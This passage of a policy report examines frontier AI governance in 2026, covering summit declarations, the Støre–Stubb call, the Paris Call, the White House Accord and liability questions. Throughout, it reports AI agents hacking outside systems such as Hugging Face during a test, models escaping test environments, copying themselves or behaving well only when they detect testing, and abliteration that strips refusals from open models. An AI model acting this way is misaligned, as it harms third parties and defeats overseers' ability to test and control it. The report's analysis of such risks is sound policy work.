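On 18 November, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February change. They had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Some signatories want much slower AI development and others want it to go faster, so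 the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of support for any particular remedy.

Amodei's essay at the end of November reads partly as an answer to such critics. He wrote that the "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He conceded in a footnote that a company can set an example without being in the lead, though less powerfully. This concession weakens the case for staying ahead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage and sometimes does not, and that even its best practices are far from adequate.

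Anthropic also took some new steps. It adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day waiting period before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, and it delayed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland's group estimated how much time such measures would gain:

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
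| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it kept this up during rapid progress | About 2 weeks |

In the group's model, the six-week delay to training would hold back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thought this estimate slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers continued their other work during the delay. The forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that Anthropic's restrictions, though real, would gain only a small fraction of the year or two that Amodei wants.

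### Executives who oppose controls, and the fear of a global authority

Some technology executives oppose the whole approach. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI companies should build as fast as they can, and that the greatest risk was China achieving global dominance in AI. He compared the push for AI rules to the campaign for Prohibition, in which sincere reformers gave cover to bootleggers who profited from the ban. In 2025, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied this. Unlike Amodei, Huang supports the use of Chinese AI models, according to 凤凰网.

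These critics also have commercial interests. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and a worldwide limit on training could reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. If commercial interest is a reason to discount Amodei's case for controls, it is equally a reason to discount the critics' case against them.

Another objection is that a body strong enough to control superintelligence might become too powerful. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the software company Palantir, has warned that people frightened of AI and other dangers might accept a single world government that they could never escape. An agency with the right to close any large data centre would need to know what every one of these centres was doing. Whoever controlled the agency could spy on competitors, or ban everyone else from developing a technology while secretly developing it themselves.

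Governments could reduce this risk by keeping the agency's task narrow and dividing control over it, as the IAEA's members do through a 35-nation board. They also have to weigh it against the risk of having no such agency. One of the futures Altman described to OpenAI's staff in October was a single company so far ahead that it could stop all the others, and nobody outside that company would have a vote.

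The danger of concentrated power also depends on what the international body does. A shared laboratory of the kind Hassabis has proposed would own the most capable system in the world, so a faction that took control of the laboratory would also control the system. An inspectorate could stop other people's projects but would not own a superintelligence. People who fear concentrated power therefore have more reason to oppose merging all the leading projects than to oppose inspections.

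## Declarations by governments, from Bletchley Park to the 2026 Paris Call

Most of what governments have agreed about frontier AI is in non-binding declarations. They adopted declarations at four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026, and smaller groups of leaders issued two more texts in the autumn of 2026. Governments have created neither the powerful authority that Thiel fears nor the inspectorate that OpenAI proposed in 2023.

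The danger of losing control of AI was prominent in the declarations of 2023 and 2024. It almost disappeared from those of 2025 and early 2026, then returned after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But the United States and China, which had both signed the first declaration, did not join the two latest texts.

### Four AI summits

| Summit | Who signed | Catastrophic risk or loss of control | Duty, deadline or body |
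|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | A warning of "catastrophic" harm and of problems of control | No duty; support for a research network and a plan to meet again |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries, including the US but not China, and the EU | Severe risks, including from models that evade human oversight | No duty; a plan to propose shared risk thresholds by the next summit |
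| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Nothing concrete | No duty; a platform for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, China and UK | General wording about security and trust | No duty; several voluntary projects |

Britain convened the first summit at Bletchley Park. In a written declaration quoted by Computer Weekly, 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They listed both misuse and unintended problems of control, which could arise if a system's aims do not match what people want. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Five months earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the one-sentence statement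 on the risk of extinction from AI.

The governments at Bletchley Park promised very little. They resolved to support a network of researchers on frontier AI safety, to develop policies suited to their own circumstances and to meet again in 2024. The most useful result was probably the International AI Safety Report, for which Bengio led a review of the evidence at the governments' request.

In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU went further, agreeing to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards and to develop compatible safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They were also more specific about loss of control, saying that a model might evade its safeguards, deceive people, or copy itself without permission.

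With a shared threshold, developers would have known in advance which test result required them to act, and other countries could have repeated the test. For example, governments could have agreed that a model needs extra security if it copies itself to an outside computer in more than one test out of a hundred. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

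The leaders of ten countries and the EU also backed cooperation between national AI safety institutes. This led to an international network in November 2024. Its members later removed "safety" from its name.

The thresholds did not appear in the Paris declaration. CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit* describes a deliberate shift from safety to "action", meaning mainly AI adoption. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* judged that the organisers had "not so much deprioritised as excised" discussions of risk. Companies' safety frameworks and emerging security threats were discussed only at side events in hotels around the city, and delegates heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction.

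Knott pointed out in *Paris AI Summit summary* that the declaration contains nothing concrete about AI safety and does not mention the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio's team had published less than two weeks before. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, complained that the governments had ignored what they agreed at Bletchley Park about systems smarter than humans.

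Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the declaration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain refused, apparently for different reasons. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry. The British government complained that the declaration was unclear about global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* suggests that Britain may have been defending the legacy of Bletchley Park. A wish to stay close to Washington would explain the refusal equally well. Either way, a government's refusal to sign is weak evidence of how much it worries about AI.

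Attention to AI risks may have declined less than the declarations suggest. While politicians in Paris talked about investment, researchers at the side events reported a year of progress on managing those risks, and the EU was drafting a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI.

At New Delhi a year later, the United States and Britain signed again. The governments supported secure and trustworthy AI in general terms and listed voluntary projects, many meant to spread the technology to more countries. They did not take up Altman's suggestion, made at New Delhi, of a body like the IAEA. The American delegation, led by Kratsios, rejected global governance of AI there too, but it could still sign the declaration because signing required nothing of the United States that conflicted with that position.

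### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies made more specific promises than governments. On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

Each company promised to decide how much risk from its models would be intolerable, to explain how it would keep risk below that level, and not to develop or deploy any model for which it could not do so. Each also promised to publish a safety framework containing these thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025.

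That last promise was easy to check because it had a deadline. A month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies that had published such a policy. So most of the twenty did roughly what they had said, which is a fairly good result for a promise that no law enforced, though the others suffered no penalty.

The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company sets its own threshold. Suppose one company decides to stop if a model can carry out a cyberattack without help, while another stops only if the attack could shut down a national power grid. Both could get the same results from testing the same model, but only one would have to stop. A company can also keep its promise by moving its threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which showed how easily a developer can rewrite its own policy. The Seoul commitments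 gave other companies and governments no procedure for objecting.

### The September 2026 call for control of frontier AI

The executives' and researchers' warnings in September 2026 quickly affected some governments. On 16 September, a week after Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger issued a public warning, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had said governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had announced that they were losing control of their products. Støre was already discussing the matter with colleagues abroad.

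Five days later, Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". The leaders who signed it wrote that capable systems had recently got round the safeguards on tests and broken into real computer systems. They also cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that AI development might outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The call addressed control more directly than any summit declaration since Seoul.

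*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) officially listed 22 signatories on 21 September. They were Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, with both the president and the prime minister signing for Finland. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) also gives 20 countries. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, as the text was open to new signatures, or someone may have counted the two Finnish signatories as two countries.

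The signatories came from every inhabited continent except South America. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

#### Testing and access

The leaders wanted companies to have safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". Only a law can make such tests mandatory in any lasting way. Most of these leaders head governments that could propose such a law, and the EU already has one, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. But the leaders did not promise new legislation. A rule requiring tests before release also would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.

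The leaders wanted qualified evaluators to have "sufficient access to assess risks". How much access is sufficient depends on the risk. An evaluator can find out whether a model gives instructions for making a pathogen by asking it questions. But to find out whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, the evaluator may need to see its internal reasoning or training records, which companies guard much more closely. Under the September text, each company can still decide what access is sufficient.

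#### Incident reports and an international institution

The leaders asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They did not define "serious" or say who should receive the reports. They also wanted countries in all regions to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Without that access, a government such as Kenya's would have to rely on a foreign company or safety institute to judge whether a model was dangerous.

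In their boldest request, the leaders asked UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that would set standards, enable verification, and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". This is the closest a group of governments has come to OpenAI's 2023 proposal, but the agency OpenAI proposed would have inspected AI systems itself and restricted their deployment. An institution that enables verification might do no more than help national evaluators compare their methods.

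Its power to convene states would also depend on details that the leaders left open. Suppose the threshold is the ability to do a month of AI research without human help, and a laboratory in California builds a model that passes it. The institution could call a meeting only if the laboratory, the US government or an outside evaluator reported the model, and none of them would have to unless American law or a treaty required it. If the states did meet, they might ask for a pause, demand more tests or only exchange information. Before any of this, they would have to agree on the threshold, a step governments had planned in Seoul more than two years earlier.

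The UN General Assembly could set up such an institution, as it did the scientific panel on AI, but states would need a treaty to give its inspectors a right of entry. At the Security Council two days later, Kratsios rejected that kind of global governance.

### Who joined the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference. About 50 people took part, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Although it is titled a call, it is a declaration in which the signatories themselves make promises. Unusually, governments and companies signed the same text.

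The number of signatories depends on the date. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments, ten companies and four civil society organisations on 9 November, and noted that the list was still growing. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments and nine companies the next day:

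| | On the list of 10 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |

The countries added were Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Dutch list leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer that was on the Canadian list. It also leaves out the civil society organisations, which included Bengio's LawZero and the French group SaferAI.

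The British case shows how quickly the lists changed. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, joined the discussion on 9 November and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. It does not mention a signature, but by the following morning Britain was on the Dutch government's list.

The published texts also differ by one word. In the Canadian version, the participants agreed on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The French and Dutch versions add "verification", as in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Canadian text may be an earlier draft. The addition is welcome because several executives had asked governments to work on verification, but the word appears only in a description of the day's discussions, and the participants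 did not promise to verify anything.

### What the signatories promised

The drafters chose their verbs carefully. Signatories "commit" to some things and only "recognise" or "acknowledge" others.

| Signatories | What they commit or agree to do | What they recognise or acknowledge |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | Build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks; publish evaluation results that are not sensitive; comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise; share information and develop early warnings | The value of better reporting of serious cyber and AI control incidents |
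| Governments | Offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels | The need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders |
| AI developers | Disclose what their models can do, their limitations and known risks; support independent evaluation where appropriate; build in ways to shut models down | The danger of people removing safeguards; the importance of constant risk management and of protecting staff who report problems |

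The promise to build shutdown mechanisms is the most useful one for preventing a loss of control. It applies "during training and internal use", so it covers the period when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The September call was only for tests before deployment. Shutdown could mean restricting or pausing a model as well as switching it off completely.

But developers promised this only for operations "within their control". If a group of agents escapes and starts running on hijacked computers in several countries, it will keep running there even if the developer switches off its own data centre. That is close to the disaster Amodei fears. A company that releases model weights, as Mistral AI does for many of its models, also cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

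The developers also acknowledged the danger that users can remove the safeguards from these open models. In one method, called abliteration, someone edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. The signatories wanted to address this while keeping the benefits of open models for research, but they did not suggest how.

Two qualifications weaken the Paris Call's promise on outside evaluation. Developers will support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already gave evaluators a few days with each finished model could claim to have kept the promise without changing its practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to admit embedded evaluators, so the Paris Call added little for them.

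All signatories also committed to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards, under the oversight of national authorities. The clause relies on standards set elsewhere. A developer that sells models in the EU must comply with the AI Act whether or not it has signed, and in a country with no standards for frontier AI, the clause requires nothing. It could still matter if a national authority recognised a voluntary standard, perhaps one written by the industry, because the companies would already have promised to follow it.

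The signatories agreed to less on incident reporting than Altman, Amodei and Delangue had requested at the Security Council. They recognised the value of better reporting and agreed to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They did not define a serious incident, set a deadline for reporting one or say who should receive reports.

The only specific promise governments made for themselves was to offer channels for whistleblowers. Employees with reasonable grounds should be able to report a systemic risk without fear of dismissal or a lawsuit. It is easy to check whether a government has opened such a channel. The EU opened one for breaches of its AI Act in 2025, so its member states may have little left to do. Employees in San Francisco would gain less because the US government has not signed.

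The governments' position on liability is vaguer. The signatories recognised that legal frameworks need to clarify which country's law should decide who pays for damage. This was not obvious when OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and got into an Australian app.

### What happens if a signatory breaks a promise

The Paris Call provides no consequences for breaking a promise. It has no deadlines, no secretariat to collect reports and no procedure for removing a signatory. The governments did not agree on a date to review progress. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth, and notes that the Call contains no shared limits on risk.

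The criticism is fair, although other laws might offer some help. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive their customers. If a developer advertised a shutdown mechanism that it had never built, a regulator could bring a case. Investors might also sue if the company had sold them shares based on that claim. Either would need to show that the company had misled people about something important to them. A developer that built a poor shutdown mechanism, or took five years to build one, could probably defend itself by arguing that the text specifies very little.

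Publicity is the other possible sanction. It works best when outsiders can see a breach, as they could when companies missed the Seoul deadline for publishing their frameworks. The Paris Call would be easier to enforce this way if its signatories had promised, for instance, to test their shutdown mechanisms every six months and publish the results.

### How strong the clauses are

The form of these agreements has changed little since 2023, as one clause from each text shows. The scores use the three measures of legal strength: how binding a rule is, how clearly it defines conduct, and how much authority it gives a third party.

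| Text | Clause, in summary | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Governments will support a research network | Low | Low | Low |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | Governments will work on shared risk thresholds | Low | Low | Low |
| Seoul companies, 2024 | Each company will publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | Low | High | Low |
| Paris, 2025 | AI should be open, inclusive and ethical | Low | Low | Low |
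| New Delhi, 2026 | AI should be secure and trustworthy | Low | Low | Low |
| September call, 2026 | UN members should explore creating an international institution | Low | Low | Low |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Developers will build in ways to shut down models within their control | Low | Moderate | Low |

Obligation is low throughout, although the word "commit" in the Paris Call expresses a firmer intention than "call for" in the September text.

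The September clause scores low on delegation even though it concerns an international institution, because the leaders have only asked others to explore creating one.

The shutdown clause scores higher for precision because it states what developers must build and the stages at which it must work. An engineer could start a specification from it, but would still have to ask how fast the shutdown must happen, who may order it and how often someone should test it. The Seoul companies' promise to publish is more precise, since anyone could check on the day of the Paris summit whether a document was online. But unlike a published framework, a working shutdown mechanism might stop a dangerous model.

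### Who stayed out of both 2026 texts

Across the official lists of 21 September and 10 November, 24 countries signed at least one of the two texts. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. France, Japan and Britain signed only the November text. Germany, Australia, Spain and Singapore, among others, signed only the September call, as did von der Leyen.

Some of these absences probably had little to do with the content, since leaders with their own plans have some reason not to sign someone else's. France was about to host its own Security Council meeting when Støre and Stubb published their call, and the Paris Call later cited that call as part of the groundwork. Burnham said the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20.

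The absence of the United States, China and India from both texts matters more. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussion, but his government did not sign. Since the leading AI developers are American and Chinese, the governments that signed have little direct authority over the training of the most capable models. They can regulate what companies sell in their own countries, and a large market such as the EU or Japan can use that power to influence a foreign developer. But a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally without selling it in those markets.

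The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic partly make up for this. Both companies promised in the Paris Call to build shutdown mechanisms, even though their own government had promised nothing. But neither list of signatories includes Google, Meta, Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI had all signed the company commitments in Seoul. The Paris Call therefore includes fewer of the main competitors than the Seoul commitments did, which makes it less useful to a company that is willing to slow down only if the others do.

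Burnham's plan for the G20 could bring back the United States, China and India, which are all members. On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact", which would call for people to be able to intervene in AI systems, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Some version of each measure is already in the September call or the Paris Call, but the three countries' signatures would be new.

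Agreement in the G20 will be hard to reach. Only eight of its 19 member countries had signed either of the autumn texts by 10 November. South Korea, which hosted the summit where governments first agreed to work on risk thresholds, had signed neither. Because the G20 works by consensus, Burnham may have to choose between a text as general as New Delhi's, which nearly everyone could sign, and a more specific one that the United States or China would block. A requirement to report serious incidents may be the best compromise, since those two countries have already agreed to a limited version of it with each other.

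## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The United States joined neither of the declarations on frontier AI that other governments issued in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, six days after the Security Council meeting, President Trump responded to the executives' warnings by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six American companies.

Several of these executives had asked governments for common standards, incident reports and ways to check that other countries keep their commitments. In the accord, they instead made promises about how their own companies would control their models. The promises are voluntary, cover companies from only one country, and do not limit how capable a model may become or how fast it may improve.

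### Who signed

According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for SpaceXAI (which many reports still call xAI) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Sam Altman was giving a speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which both joined the Seoul commitments in 2024, did not sign.

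The accord's text fits on one page, with the signatures on a second. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026), which quotes much of the document, reports that it also has a plainer title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump signed it too, but all the main tasks are for the companies.

### The four layers of control

The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits".

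| Layer | What the companies promised | What each company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; to ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which tests to run, and which results are bad enough to stop work |
| Internal check | To give a team the power to ensure that the controls work as intended and that someone fixes any problems | The team's size and access, and how quickly to fix a problem |
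| Outside audit | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work as intended | Who does the audit, how often, with what access, and whether to publish the results |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of the board receive reports from the other three layers and ensure that someone fixes any problems | Who sits on the committee, and whether it can halt a training run or a release |

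The promise about hacking is the most demanding because it is about results, so outsiders can tell that a company has broken it when one of its models hacks into somebody's computers. Mascellino links the wording to recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models had all reached beyond their test environments.

The second layer does not specify what the internal team should examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) distinguishes risks in the model, such as dangerous abilities or safety tests that do not measure what they should, from risks in the systems around it, such as weak access controls or poor monitoring. A team that examined only the systems could approve a laboratory's access controls and monitoring without checking whether its model behaves differently when it detects a test.

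Outside auditors have a similar problem. They are to assess whether a company's controls work "as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a company's rule were that staff review every alarm within a week, it would pass the audit as long as they met that deadline. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for only five days, so a review within the deadline could have come after the attack ended. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against standards that somebody else wrote, but AI auditors will have no equivalent until a government or the AI companies supply one. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices.

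The company also chooses its auditor and presumably pays for the work. The embedded evaluators Amodei and Altman had promised earlier that month would meet this layer's requirements, but so would a consultant who visits once a year.

By hearing directly from safety teams, the board committee could give them a way around superiors who don't act on their warnings. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had seen the danger but could not get their superiors to act.

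How well this works depends on the board. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already asks developers to make the board or a similar body responsible for providing assurance that they manage serious risks adequately. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all accepted that part of the code in 2025, while Meta refused to sign, so the fourth layer probably adds most at Meta. But Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors meant to oversee the company.

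### What "morally binding" means in law

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but that description has no legal effect. The accord is not a treaty, because companies cannot normally make treaties, and it is not a regulation, because no agency issued it under a statute. It is probably not a contract either. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, or if someone reasonably relied on the promise and was harmed as a result.

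As with the Paris Call, consumer and securities law could still apply to a company that lied about its controls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, would have to show that the lie mattered to customers. The accord makes this a little easier to show, because the signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology.

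The FTC's remedy for a first offence is often mild. In 2011 it accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking its privacy promises, and the company settled without paying a fine. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating that settlement. An AI company that deceived its customers might get an order to change its practices and face large penalties only if it disobeyed. The FTC also answers to an administration that prefers companies to police themselves, although state attorneys general can bring cases under their own consumer laws.

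Courts usually dismiss investor lawsuits based on vague assurances, such as a statement that safety is critical. A statement that an independent auditor had examined the company's controls in October would be easier to test, because a court could establish whether the audit took place. Investors would also have to show that they lost money because of the false statement and, in most cases, that the company made it knowingly or recklessly. They would find it harder to sue over general dangers that the company had disclosed. According to Basu, Anthropic's draft prospectus for its share sale warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

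Directors could face a separate claim. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, let a shareholder's lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no committee or regular procedure for overseeing food safety. An AI company's board that never set up its safety committee, or that ignored the committee's reports, might face a similar suit after a disaster. Such suits are hard to win, and directors who read the reports but make a poor decision are usually not liable.

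All of these laws punish deception or neglect. A company that openly withdrew from the accord would break none of them.

### From promises to legislation

The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps whether or not they were required to. Basu calls the reference to future laws vague. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Washington was considering giving the agreement legal force. At the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

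Congress could already work from the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill from Representative Jay Obernolte dated two months before the accord. The bill would create federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier AI, and its full title refers to independent evaluation and reporting. To strengthen the accord, legislators would have to settle questions it leaves open, including who may audit a company, what standard applies, which results the company must publish and what penalty follows a failure.

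In June the administration applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Fable and Mythos, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In early August it reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models but kept it secret. The September accord is public, so journalists and investors can ask each company whether it has done what it promised. The June export controls suggest that companies may follow a voluntary agreement partly because they know what the government could do if they didn't.

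By early December there was little public sign of progress under the accord. No signatory appears to have published an outside audit under it, and the six companies do not appear to have issued joint standards. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, but it had promised to do so before it signed. This is weak evidence that the companies have done nothing, because they never promised to publish anything or to meet a deadline. But outsiders can't yet tell whether a company has built all four layers or none.

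### Sacks's case for acting without waiting

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, had been arguing for this approach since Amodei's essay on pacing. He told Bloomberg that making products safe is one of a company's basic duties, and that the companies should not demand exemptions from antitrust law or liability in return. He said it felt as though they were bargaining with the government (凤凰网). After the signing, he wrote that the companies were now "accepting responsibility".

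Sacks was mainly arguing against waiting for the US government. His argument applies even more strongly to an international agreement, which would take longer. The companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared. Negotiating a treaty can take years, and some of the most important states may then decline to join. A company also knows its own systems better than any diplomat does, and can fix a leaky test environment without China's agreement.

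Sacks would rather hold AI companies liable in court for their products than have the government approve models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, that a company releasing unsafe technology could face civil or even criminal cases. He was also open to narrow rules on transparency and auditing if the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies. That condition is stricter than the accord, which does not define independence.

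Product liability fits the summer's incidents poorly because it concerns products that a company has put on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software and apply from 9 December 2026, compensate individuals, not businesses such as Hugging Face. A business would have to rely on other law, for example by proving the developer was negligent.

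Liability also deters less when the possible damage exceeds what a company could pay. Suppose that launching a model three months early is worth $10 billion to a developer and adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected damage is $20 billion, so the launch is bad for society. But if the developer has only $500 billion to lose, its own expected cost is $5 billion, so it still gains by launching. If loss of control killed large numbers of people, there might also be nobody left to sue or to pay damages.

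Other critics doubted the companies' good faith. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsweek argued that morality is a poor way to regulate such a dangerous technology and is perhaps the last word people associate with American boardrooms. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, warned against trusting technology billionaires. Bolt (2026) replied in *Ro Khanna Says You Can’t Trust Tech Billionaires* that the accord does not ask anyone to trust them. The outside audit supports Bolt's reply in principle, but the public still has to trust the company because it picks the auditor and can keep the report secret.

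Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". He and Sacks disagree mainly about the cause of the danger. If the main cause is carelessness, each company can correct it alone, and the accord describes sensible ways to do so. But better internal controls won't solve the problem if the main cause is competition that pushes even careful companies to move too fast. All six companies could build the four layers and still race each other, and no Chinese developer has promised anything under the accord.

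The accord does not prevent the United States from also seeking an international agreement. Outside audits could make such an agreement easier to verify, because a government can hardly assure another that its companies are complying if no independent auditor has inspected them. The accord would weaken the case for an international agreement only if politicians treated it as sufficient, as Sacks came close to doing.

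### The order that renamed AI

On the same day as the accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence" (SI) the official name for AI. He had proposed the new name at the UN a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then let his social media followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence", according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

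The order applies to new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep the old wording, so a federal agency may now publish guidance on "SI" under a law about "AI". Wiley warned in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that federal language could also diverge from state laws and industry standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes many of the voluntary standards that AI companies use, has begun changing its wording.

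In the 2026 accord, the United States and its leading companies agreed on controls for frontier models, including those already in use. But "super intelligence" already had a technical meaning, as Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'*, so a future reader could easily conclude from the title that they had agreed on how to control machines far more intelligent than people. The term also refers to AI in general in the name of the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced a few days later and which is led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

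The accord and the executive order, both of 29 September, are also easy to confuse. Stanciuc's article seems to treat the page with the executives' signatures as part of the order, while Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, correctly calls the accord separate. The difference matters because an executive order binds federal agencies, while the accord is not binding on anyone.

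The same confusion could affect international talks. If American diplomats offered to discuss "the safe development of Super Intelligence", another government might think they were offering to negotiate limits on systems beyond human abilities, when the diplomats meant AI of any kind. Negotiators can avoid this by defining the term in the text of an agreement. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a legal definition to put before Congress. That period ended in late November, and the White House does not appear to have published a proposal by early December.

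## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel

Xi Jinping ended a three-day state visit to Washington on 25 September 2026, four days before Trump signed his order. Between the visit and the order, the two governments announced, in separate statements, a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and an incident channel through which each can tell the other about AI accidents or attacks. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", while the Chinese government called it AI.

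Even a modest agreement between the two countries with most of the leading AI developers could matter a great deal, but this one is very modest. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was working.

### Earlier talks in Geneva, Lima and New York

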